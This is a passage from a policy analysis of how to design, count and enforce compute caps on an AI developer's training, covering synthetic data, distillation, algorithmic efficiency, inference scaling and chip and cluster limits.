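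When a developer trains on synthetic data, license drafters also have to decide whether to count the compute that trained the older model that generated it. The Commission excludes the older model's training compute in the related case of distillation.

### Failed runs and experiments

Large training runs often fail partway through, and engineers restart them from a saved copy called a checkpoint, losing the work done since it was saved. If the licensee loses 5% of its work this way, the formula based on the model still gives 4.8×10^26, while the hardware total rises to 5.05×10^26.

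The Commission's general rule seems to exclude lost work, which contributed nothing to the model. That is fair to the licensee, but a company could label a run a failure and then reuse what it produced. To prevent this, the license could exclude lost work only if the licensee logs the failure promptly and reuses nothing from the run, including weights and generated data.

It is harder to decide whether to count experiments. The Commission leaves out compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches, which they compare to earlier research that informs any new model. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches, because developers sometimes train several models with different settings and keep the best. Under the exclusion, the licensee could train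 four models at 4.8×10^26 each, release the strongest, and report nothing for the other three, even though choosing among the four helped it get a strong model.

The Commission also assumes in its wording that people do the learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe developers trying to automate large parts of AI research. If AI agents run an experiment, interpret the results and rewrite the training code, humans may not have learned the lesson, and the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. The licensee would answer that its staff approved the change. A court would have to decide how much a person must understand before a lesson counts as "learnt by humans".

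If the licensee also spent 0.7×10^26 on experiments that it abandoned, the rules would produce these totals:

| Activity | FLOP (×10^26) | European Commission | California and New York | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.8 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 0.5 | Counts | Unclear | Counts |
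| Abandoned experiments | 0.7 | Excluded | Probably excluded | Counts |
| **Total** | **7.0** | **6.3** | **5.8 or 6.3** | **7.0** |

All of these totals exceed the cap, but a slightly smaller project could pass under one rule and fail under another. Counting experiments toward each model can also cause disputes about which model an experiment was for. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research will always leave some gray areas. A company-wide compute limit handles experiments better because no one has to assign them to a model.

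### Inherited and merged models

A licensee can take an existing model, its own or someone else's, and train it further. The European Commission tells developers to include the compute used to produce any weights they build on. California and New York include "the original training run", but neither makes clear whether that covers a run by a different company. The natural reading is that it does, since the total describes how much compute went into the model.

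Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to train models that others have released for free, because nobody may know how much was used and everyone else can download the models too. Those are good reasons in a reporting law, but under a cap the exemption would let a licensee download an open model trained with 4×10^26 FLOP, add 4.5×10^26 of its own, and report only 4.5×10^26 for a model trained with 8.5×10^26. The license should count inherited compute and provide a way to estimate it when the original developer hasn't published a figure. The number of active parameters and training tokens would be enough for a rough estimate.

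Laws and bills also contain tests for when a modified model becomes a new one. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that in the EU, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, used a fixed figure of 3×10^25. Both tests decide who has legal duties. If a drafter used the one-third test to exempt small changes from a cap, the licensee could add 1.6×10^26 to its 4.8×10^26 model without any of it counting. The safer rule is to keep a running total of the compute used to train the model and every later version built from its weights, and never reset it.

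Under that rule, a model at 4.95×10^26 would have almost no room for updates, including training to refuse dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt such work if the developer can show that it reduces risk without adding capability. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. A small separate allowance, which the licensee may use only with the regulator's approval, would permit urgent fixes without letting the licensee decide what counts as safety training.

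Developers can also merge models by combining their weights. For example, a licensee could train a base model with 3.6×10^26 FLOP, make three copies, and train each with another 0.8×10^26 FLOP to specialize in coding, biology or mathematics. Each copy totals 4.4×10^26 FLOP and complies with the cap. The licensee then averages the three into one model. Adding the three totals gives 13.2×10^26 FLOP but counts the shared base three times. Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the specialized training, which gives 6.0×10^26 FLOP and exceeds the cap.

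When a developer instead uses several existing models as parts of a larger one, they recommend counting only the part with the most compute, although they acknowledge that a developer could use this looser method to hide FLOP. If the licensee assembled its three specialists this way, the count would be 4.4×10^26 FLOP. A cap should use the stricter method for both techniques, or the licensee will choose the one with the lower count. Merging usually adds less capability than the same compute would add in a single run, so the stricter method somewhat overstates what a merged model can do, but the licensee can avoid this by not merging.

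### Number formats and repeated calculations

Chips process shorter numbers faster. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the licensee's fleet could reach the cap in about 72 days instead of 145. A limit of 347 million chip-hours, set for 16-bit training, would permit 10^27 operations with 8-bit training.

The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever the number format. The evidence mostly supports this. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, 32-bit training produces only a marginally better model than 16-bit training. If so, a licensee that uses shorter number formats reaches its cap sooner but gains little additional capability within it.

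Alternatively, a license could weight operations by precision and express the total in "standard FLOPs". In one proposed scale, an 8-bit multiplication counts as 1.0, a 16-bit one as 1.2, a 32-bit one as 1.3 and a 64-bit one as 1.33, while one 4-bit format counts as 0.7. The licensee's pretraining run would come to 5.8×10^26 standard FLOPs at 16 bits, 4.8×10^26 at 8 bits and 3.4×10^26 at 4 bits. The weights are negotiable under the proposal, which suggests basing them on experiments that train the same model in different formats.

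Such weights would be more accurate than equal counting if the experiments were reliable. But licensees could litigate every coefficient, and one that is too low creates a loophole. At a weight of 0.7, a cap of 5×10^26 standard FLOPs permits 7.1×10^26 actual operations. If developers learned to train in 4 bits with almost no loss of quality, the cap would in effect rise by more than 40% without any decision by the regulator. The scoring system in the US chip export rules would be worse for this purpose, because it multiplies operations by the number of bits. A licensee that moved from 16 bits to 8 could double its operations and keep the same score. Equal counting is cruder but probably the better choice for a cap.

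A cap on "floating-point operations" might miss some training, because chips can also calculate with integers. For example, researchers have built models that replace most multiplications with simple additions on very short numbers. The wording in SB 53 and RAISE would cover these models. Erben and colleagues mention that the 6 in the training formula could fall to 0.16 for such a design, but that figure comes from a comparison of energy use. A licensee that used it could report a 4.8×10^26 run as 1.3×10^25. Erben and colleagues actually recommend counting the operations performed, and that is the rule to put in a license.

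Recomputation matters less, but it can push an honest licensee over the cap. Training needs the intermediate results of each forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them adds two operations per parameter per token without improving the model. This raises the 6 in the formula to 8 and the licensee's run from 4.8×10^26 to 6.4×10^26. The Commission excludes recomputation from the count, while Casper and colleagues consider its exclusion a potential loophole.

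Excluding recomputation seems right for a cap on each model, if the license also excludes it from the definition of utilization. If a training run uses 40% of the chips' peak speed for necessary work and repeats every forward pass, the monitors will show about 53%. An examiner who puts 53% into the hardware formula could then find a violation where the licensee's engineers, using 40%, find none.

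### A cap on each model or on the whole company

A cap on each model does not limit how many models the licensee trains, and its fleet could complete two and a half capped runs a year. The alternative is a compute budget for the whole company. A budget of 1.25×10^26 FLOP per quarter for all AI development would let the licensee use its full fleet for about 36 days each quarter. The pretraining run alone would use nearly a year's budget, and the whole project, at 7.0×10^26 FLOP, would take six quarters.

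A company-wide budget avoids most disputes about what to count, because it covers everything run on the company's chips, including reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation, failed runs, abandoned experiments and recomputation. A drawback for the regulator is that the licensee would also have a reason to cut waste, and could then make more progress within the same budget.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a broader case for regulating companies instead of models. They point out that OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved on earlier models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning during use, and that its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding. They also doubt that a system of dozens or hundreds of small models is safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Some dangers have little to do with model size,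 such as poor protection of research secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Companies change more slowly than training methods, so a rule based on a company's characteristics should need fewer revisions.

They propose, as an illustration, that regulation should apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This threshold only determines which companies are regulated, and they take no position on what those companies should have to do. A license already applies to a company, so a scaling cap in a license follows their advice to regulate companies. Their criticisms of compute as a measure still apply to the number in the cap, whether it covers one model or the whole firm.

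New York's amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York and California now both reserve their heaviest duties for frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A dollar limit would work poorly as the cap itself because the price of compute falls, so a fixed budget would buy more operations every year. But dollars are useful for measuring work that the licensee buys from others. When it buys synthetic data from another company, it may not know how many operations the seller used, but it will have an invoice. Casper and colleagues would count such purchases and accept estimates based on market prices. They also note that human-written data is expensive but uses no compute,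 while machine-written data is the reverse, so a developer can shift between them to stay under a single limit. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, valued training compute at average published cloud prices. Licensees could use the same method as a standard way to convert invoices into operations.

The company-wide budget needs its own rule for what counts. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. That would cover a subsidiary set up to hold extra chips, but probably not an independent laboratory that trains half of a model under contract. New York's definition of a "person" is more useful against that arrangement because it includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The budget should also cover rented chips, or the licensee could move its experiments to a cloud provider.

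The hardest line to draw is between development and serving customers. A cap is meant to let the licensee keep its business, so ordinary customer use has to stay outside the budget. But the licensee can save a customer's conversation and train on it later, and the compute that produced the conversation has then served both purposes. The license could count that compute against the budget in the quarter when the licensee first trains on the conversation. Models that keep learning while customers use them would be harder to deal with. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether all the compute used to run such a model should count as training, and observe that this would make the total so large that it would be a poor measure of capability. Until regulators have a better answer, the license could require the licensee to get permission before letting a deployed model update its own weights.

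Safety testing needs an exemption too. The Commission already excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) from a model's total. The exemption matters more in a company-wide budget, because without it the licensee could train more by testing less.

A quarterly budget also can't replace the cap on each model. If the licensee put every operation into one model, it would reach 5×10^26 after a year and 10^27 after two without exceeding its allowance. If it could also carry unused compute forward, it could save for a year and then do a year's training in under five months. A drafter should therefore use both limits and ban carrying unused compute forward. The count for each model can then be fairly narrow, covering pretraining, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, private synthetic data and any inherited weights. The company-wide budget covers the experiments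 and failed runs that are hard to assign to a particular model.

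## How algorithmic efficiency and distillation weaken a compute cap

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models as training methods and data improve, even if the licensee and the regulator agree on how to count every operation. A model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. The licensee can also improve its model by training it on the outputs of a stronger one or by letting it work longer on each answer, and neither has to add much to the training compute that the license counts.

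### Effective compute

Researchers express an improvement in methods as the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, its efficiency gain is 2. As Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, explains, effective compute is the compute a developer actually uses multiplied by this gain. If methods improve by a steady factor g each year, then after t years:

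effective compute = C × g^t

Here C is the actual training compute, and the starting date is the day the license condition takes effect. Suppose g is 3, meaning that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If C stays at the cap of 5×10^26 FLOP, effective compute rises to 1.5×10^27 FLOP after one year and 4.5×10^27 FLOP after two. The licensee could then lawfully train a model that would have required nine times the cap on the starting date.

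To hold effective compute at 5×10^26, the regulator would have to divide the cap by g every year. With g at 3, the cap would fall to about 1.7×10^26 after one year and 5.6×10^25 after two. If the license reduced the cap every six months instead, each reduction would divide it by about 1.7, and the first would bring it to 2.9×10^26.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 points a year with training compute held constant. If so, a fixed cap would prevent less than half of the usual yearly improvement. However, their estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the cap might stop most of the improvement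 or hardly any of it.

### How large is the yearly gain?

Ho and colleagues estimated g in two steps. They first looked at models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, to see how much capability extra compute buys. They then attributed the remaining improvement among leading models to better methods. In their equation, capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where k is the return on extra compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. They found that k was about 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

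g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. Meta's Llama 2 models imply a g of 4, and its Llama 3.1 models imply 20. The estimate of k depends entirely on twelve models from one company, and the full range for g is 1 to 50.

Other estimates are no more certain. Ho collected the published ones and found that their error bars ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Few companies disclose their training compute, and some of the statistical models assume that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Short gaps between releases can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

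The high estimates deserve more attention from a drafter than their reliability suggests, because they measure how quickly followers catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI, tracks the least compute that any developer has needed to match a level others had already reached. The 60 is a weighted average. The median in the same study was 16, according to Ho. Followers can copy methods that leaders have proved and train on the leaders' outputs. A capped licensee becomes a follower as its rivals move ahead, so its own g could be higher than the rate at the frontier. Its g would be lower if the license also restricted training on other models' outputs.

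Figures for the falling price of AI don't measure g, though the two are easily confused. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. That price depends on chip prices, profit margins and how efficiently companies run their models, as well as on how they trained them. Without the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the fall is only about 3-fold a year, and that figure still describes the cost of running models. It matches a common estimate for training, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the two side by side with a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A regulator shouldn't treat the agreement as confirmation. If the license used the 10-fold price figure as g, the cap would fall to 5×10^24 in two years.

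### Would the cap itself slow progress?

All these estimates come from a period when developers were using more compute every year. A capped licensee's compute would not keep growing, so its methods might improve more slowly.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations, which accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding others from the literature still left the total under 100-fold. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

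Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and found a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to Transformers, and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from developers applying more compute to a few old ones. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If they are right, a regulator that lowers the cap at the industry's g would be lowering it too fast.

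That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, as Ho points out, and the licensee's cap is billions of times larger. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and it includes no experiments on training data.

Better training text may account for most of the measured gain, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared changes in model design with changes in open datasets between 2019 and 2025. On what they call a naive interpretation of their result, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. A developer can improve its data without a larger training run. Ho also notes that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 with little growth in training compute, which better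 data explains more easily than scale does. The licensee's g is therefore probably lower than an uncapped developer's, but there is no good reason to expect it to fall to 1.

A cap could also slow progress by leaving researchers too little compute for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined this by cataloging 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP on eight chips far slower than an H100. The licensee's cap on a single model would allow more than ten million repetitions of those experiments.

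Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations. Many of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could test briefly without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware, so a limit on chips would affect them more than a limit on FLOP.

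The total compute required for algorithmic innovations that needed a significant amount of it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Under the company-wide budget of 1.25×10^26 FLOP a quarter, the licensee could run 125 projects of that size every quarter if it trained nothing else.

Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work of testing ideas at scale. That later work may use the most compute, since some methods that do well in small tests do poorly in large ones, though researchers short of compute would presumably waste less of it. The study also covers only pretraining at companies that publish their methods. But these gaps would have to be enormous to change the result for a cap set near the frontier, and the licensee could still adopt whatever its rivals published.

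### Lowering the cap, or capping effective compute

A declining cap is the simplest response to rising efficiency. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that develops its own AI models, recommends thresholds that change over time. The difficulty is choosing g, because the plausible values lead to very different sanctions:

| Yearly gain (g) | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Cap after two years (FLOP) | Time for the licensee's fleet to reach the two-year cap |
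|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5×10^26 | 1.3×10^26 | 36 days |
| 3 | 1.7×10^26 | 5.6×10^25 | 16 days |
| 6 | 8.3×10^25 | 1.4×10^25 | 4 days |
| 10 | 5.0×10^25 | 5.0×10^24 | 35 hours |
| 50 | 1.0×10^25 | 2.0×10^23 | 83 minutes |

With g at 10, Ho's best guess, the two-year cap would be half the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. A licensee could fairly call that a ban on frontier development. With g at 3, the schedule would be easier to defend but might not keep capability constant. If the true gain were 10, effective compute would rise 3.3-fold a year despite the cuts and reach about 5.6×10^27 after two years. If the true gain were 2, the licensee would lose a third of its effective compute every year.

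The most defensible choice seems to be a modest g in the schedule, perhaps 3, with a review every six months and a capability test as a backstop. The reviews matter because progress is uneven. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the move to reasoning models improved efficiency as much as the Transformer did, at least on some benchmarks. A jump like that could offset two years of scheduled cuts in a few months.

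A declining cap also needs a rule for training runs under way when the cap falls. If the cap on the starting date applies, the licensee could begin a run the day before a reduction and keep adding to it for a year. The license could instead apply the earlier cap only to runs that finish within, say, 150 days. An existing model trained with 4.8×10^26 FLOP would also exceed the first reduced cap of 2.9×10^26, so the licensee could keep offering it but could not train it further, except for safety fixes that the regulator approved.

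The alternative is to cap effective compute directly. The licensee would measure how much more efficient its current methods are than a fixed reference recipe, then multiply each run's FLOP by the result. This would account for the licensee's actual progress without requiring a guess about the industry's. But the multiplier can depend greatly on the test used, as the comparison between Transformers and LSTMs shows. The licensee could train with 6.3×10^25 FLOP if the multiplier were 7.9 but only 1.7×10^25 if it were 29, so it would prefer whichever test gave the lower multiplier.

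Multiplying separately measured gains doesn't give the combined gain either. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual innovations, they got a factor of 21.7, but the innovations together produced only 7.9. The choice of reference model matters even more. The same series of modern models shows efficiency growing 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not growing at all when measured against a standard Transformer. Effective compute is useful for deciding how fast to lower a cap, but it depends too much on these choices to determine violations.

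### How distillation works

Suppose the licensee still has a model that it trained with 2×10^27 FLOP before the violation. To pass some of that model's ability to a new one, the licensee's engineers collect tasks, such as programming problems. The older model (the teacher) answers them, usually writing out its reasoning. Software discards bad answers, for example programs that fail their tests. The engineers then train the new model (the student) to predict the remaining text, one token at a time. If they have the teacher's weights, they can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone.

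Distillation takes very little compute. If the teacher has 2×10^12 active parameters and writes 100 billion tokens, generating them takes about 4×10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 10^12 active parameters on all of them takes another 6×10^23. The total is 10^24, or 0.2% of the cap. A license that counts private synthetic data would include all of this compute, but that would barely constrain the licensee. Training the teacher took far more compute, and none of it is included in the student's total.

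Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, reviews how much compute distillation saves. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. More recently, DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train several versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Ho estimates that matching the distilled models' results through ordinary pretraining would have taken multiple orders of magnitude more compute on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only several times more on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

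Smaller students also lose more:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's mathematics score but less than half of its science score. Ho thinks distillation probably reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but doubts that it could make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Still, a several-fold reduction equals a year or more of general progress when g is 3, and the licensee could get it in weeks.

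Distillation normally brings a student model close to its teacher's capability but not beyond it, so the strongest available teacher sets a rough ceiling. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a possible way past that ceiling, in which developers give a model extra inference compute so that it produces better answers, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and its final network reached a professional standard even without searching ahead. Ord was unsure whether the method would work for language models and had seen no laboratory succeed with it. If one does, a licensee could use its own capped model as the first teacher.

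### Three kinds of teacher

The license has to treat teacher models differently depending on their source, because the source affects what the licensee knows and what evidence the inspector has.

If the teacher is the licensee's own older model, the records exist and the regulator can demand them. The regulator could then add the teacher's training compute to the student's. This would put any student of a 2×10^27 FLOP teacher over the cap, as intended, but it would also block harmless products. If the licensee distilled a lawful 4.8×10^26 FLOP model into a cheaper version that took 0.3×10^26 FLOP to train, the total of 5.1×10^26 FLOP would exceed the cap, even though the student would be weaker than a model the licensee may already sell.

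One solution is to count a much smaller student model at its teacher's compute total, without adding the student's own compute. The lower-compute version would then count as 4.8×10^26 and comply. The license could limit this treatment to students that use less than a tenth of their teacher's compute, and require the two amounts to be added in all other cases. It should also allow this treatment only once in any chain of models. Otherwise, the licensee could use the cycle Ord describes to improve a series of small students while each one still counted as 4.8×10^26.

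The clause would be safer if it covered any model whose training uses another model's outputs, scores or internal values, instead of depending on the word "distillation". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) groups distillation with kickstarting and reincarnation, in which developers use an existing model to speed up another's reinforcement learning. The paper also discusses model expansion, which enlarges a trained model instead of starting a new one.

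If a licensee uses a teacher model through another company's service, it probably doesn't know how much compute was used to train the teacher, and the other company has no duty to disclose it. Counting that compute toward the cap would require a guess, so a ban on training with external model outputs is more practical. Inspectors could look for large purchases of model access and trace where the outputs went.

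Disputes in 2026 suggest that such a ban would be hard to enforce. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from its Claude models. Ho reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion can be enough to distill R1. A buyer that needs so little data could spread its requests across many accounts or contractors. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, disputes how much of Chinese developers' progress distillation explains. It describes another route, in which other developers buy training datasets at a steep discount after leading American companies have paid heavily for them when new. A licensee could likewise buy a dataset without asking whether a model wrote it. The ban should therefore cover suppliers and require the licensee to obtain a written statement from them of how they produced the data.

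A total ban would also prohibit innocent conduct. The public web contains much AI-written text, and engineers use outside coding assistants whose code ends up in the company's software. The license could prohibit collecting external outputs for training, directly or through others, and exempt ordinary web pages and code that staff wrote with an assistant for other purposes. That would give the licensee a reason to describe its collection as incidental, so the exemption needs a volume limit.

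Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight teacher model, so a licensee can run one on its own chips without an invoice or an account with another company. Job records may then be the only evidence that it did. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A licensee allowed to distill from them could therefore stay fairly close to the frontier whatever its cap.

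It is less clear that the regulator should stop a licensee from distilling an open-weight teacher. Everyone else can download the same teacher, so a student that only matches it adds little danger. A student that combines the teacher's abilities with the licensee's own data and methods is a greater concern. The license could treat an open-weight teacher like one of the licensee's own, estimating its training compute from published parameters and training tokens, and require approval when no estimate is possible. The licensee's new models would then sometimes be weaker than those its customers could download for free, and the licensee would surely raise this in any challenge.

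### More compute for each answer

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by giving it more inference compute. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, make many attempts and select the best, or check its work and start again. Its weights don't change, so its total training compute stays the same.

Ord cites research in which increasing inference compute tenfold improved performance as much as increasing pretraining compute three to ten times. For a model at the licensee's cap, a hundredfold increase in inference would be equivalent to training with 4.5×10^27 to 5×10^28 FLOP, if the relationship held that far. It often doesn't, because performance tends to level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, though developers keep finding ways to postpone this. The gains are largest where software can check an answer, as in mathematics and programming.

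The compute needed for each answer limits how widely the licensee can do this. A model with 10^12 active parameters needs about 2×10^15 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. At the speed assumed for training, the licensee's fleet could produce 20,000 such answers a second, or 200 if each took 100 times as much compute. The lower rate is about 17 million answers a day, which would be too few for a popular product but plenty for the company's own AI research.

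A licensee could easily evade a limit on inference per answer by dividing one task among thousands of separate requests. Ord considers a lower training threshold for models that developers have prepared for heavy inference, for example 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, but warns that it would blur a clear line. The lower threshold would work badly as a cap today because most leading models now reason at length, so it would apply to nearly all of them. Ord also suggests testing models with a large inference budget, from which the regulator could at least learn what the licensee's researchers can get from a capped model.

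ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim about export controls, argues that chip controls remain effective as long as running models depends on compute. The same reasoning favors pairing a training cap with a limit on the licensee's chips, since the chips also determine how much inference the licensee can run.

### Is compute worth capping at all?

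Critics of compute thresholds such as Cohere conclude more broadly from these weaknesses that compute is a poor guide to capability and that capability is a poor guide to risk. As evidence for the first claim, Cohere cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperforms the older Falcon with 180 billion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small model trained on enough text can use a lot of compute. For the second claim, Cohere points out that risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model. Cohere has an interest in the argument because it sells models that compete with larger ones, but its point about risk is hard to dispute.

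Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that some uses of compute raise capability much more than others, and that tools such as web search change what a finished model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that laws built around the scale of pretraining could become ineffective just as new methods increase the risks. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data toward the cap addresses part of Caputo's concern, but it doesn't account for tools or inference.

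The usual reply is that compute has practical advantages no other measure offers. Casper and colleagues quote an earlier paper's list: compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and outsiders can verify it early in development. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute as a first filter for identifying models that deserve closer examination.

That reply suits a trigger threshold, where a later evaluation can correct the filter's mistakes. A cap leaves them uncorrected, so it prohibits some harmless models above the limit and allows some dangerous ones below it. A defender of caps has to argue instead that restricting compute limits a developer's progress, even if training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous any particular model is.

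The evidence for that is reasonably good. Ho concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that neither copying nor distillation is likely to make up for having a tenth as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. If that rate continued, a rival that started level with the licensee would be using about 17 times as much compute after two years. Under a fixed cap, the licensee's models would keep improving but fall further behind.

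A fixed cap with limits on distillation may be enough if the regulator wants to deny a violator the rewards of racing ahead. If the regulator wants to keep the licensee's models below a dangerous level of ability, it has to lower the cap over time and test the models as well.

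## Capping chips and clusters, and checking compute claims

A cap on the licensee's hardware restricts training and inference together, and an inspector can check it by counting chips. But it only limits the speed of computation, so a licensee can still use more total compute by running the same chips for longer.

### Chips, speed and cluster size

A cap on the number of chips is the easiest to inspect, but the licensee could stay under it while replacing old chips with faster ones. To prevent this, the license has to count every chip in a common unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an "H100-equivalent" as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or a score of 15,824 (989 × 16) on the scale that the US chip export rules use. A new chip that scored 31,648 would count as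 two, so an allowance of 100,000 would cover only 50,000 of them.

With that conversion, a cap on chips is a cap on total speed. A regulator could instead write the limit directly in FLOP/s, but it would have to specify the number format. The licensee's 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of 9.89×10^19 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s with no specified format, the same chips would be 1% below the limit or at nearly double it, depending on the format used. The export score avoids this problem because an H100 scores the same in both formats.

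A cap on cluster size restricts how much hardware can work on one run. At 40% utilization, smaller clusters take proportionally longer to reach 5×10^26 FLOP:

| Chips in the cluster | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 72 days |
| 50,000 | 289 days | 145 days |
| 25,000 | 579 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 1,447 days | 723 days |

The licensee might not find the longest runs worthwhile, because a run that takes years finishes with outdated methods. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

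longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in methods + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. With hardware improving 1.37-fold a year, methods 3-fold and spending 3.5-fold, the longest worthwhile training run is about four and a half months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later, with faster chips, better methods and more money.

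A licensee under a hardware cap gains nothing by waiting for faster chips or a larger budget, so only the improvement in methods enters the formula, which then gives 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months. In that time a cluster of 25,000 chips would perform 2.9×10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers and 5.7×10^26 with 8-bit numbers. Such a cluster limit might not keep a run below 5×10^26 FLOP, depending on the number format, so it can't replace a cap on training compute.

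### Whose chips count

Control is a better test than ownership for deciding which chips the license counts. Under this test, a chip counts if the licensee, or anyone acting with it, decides what runs on it. This covers owned and rented chips, those of affiliates, and those of a partner that trains models for the licensee under contract. If the license counted only owned chips, the licensee could avoid the cap by selling its chips to a leasing company and renting them back.

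For rented chips, the drafter also has to choose between capping the number the licensee has on any day and capping its average over a period. Suppose the licensee owns 90,000 chips and rents another 40,000 for 23 days of a 92-day quarter. Its average is exactly 100,000, but it has 130,000 during those 23 days. An average is good enough if the regulator wants to limit total compute, but the cap has to apply every day if the aim is to limit the size of the largest run.

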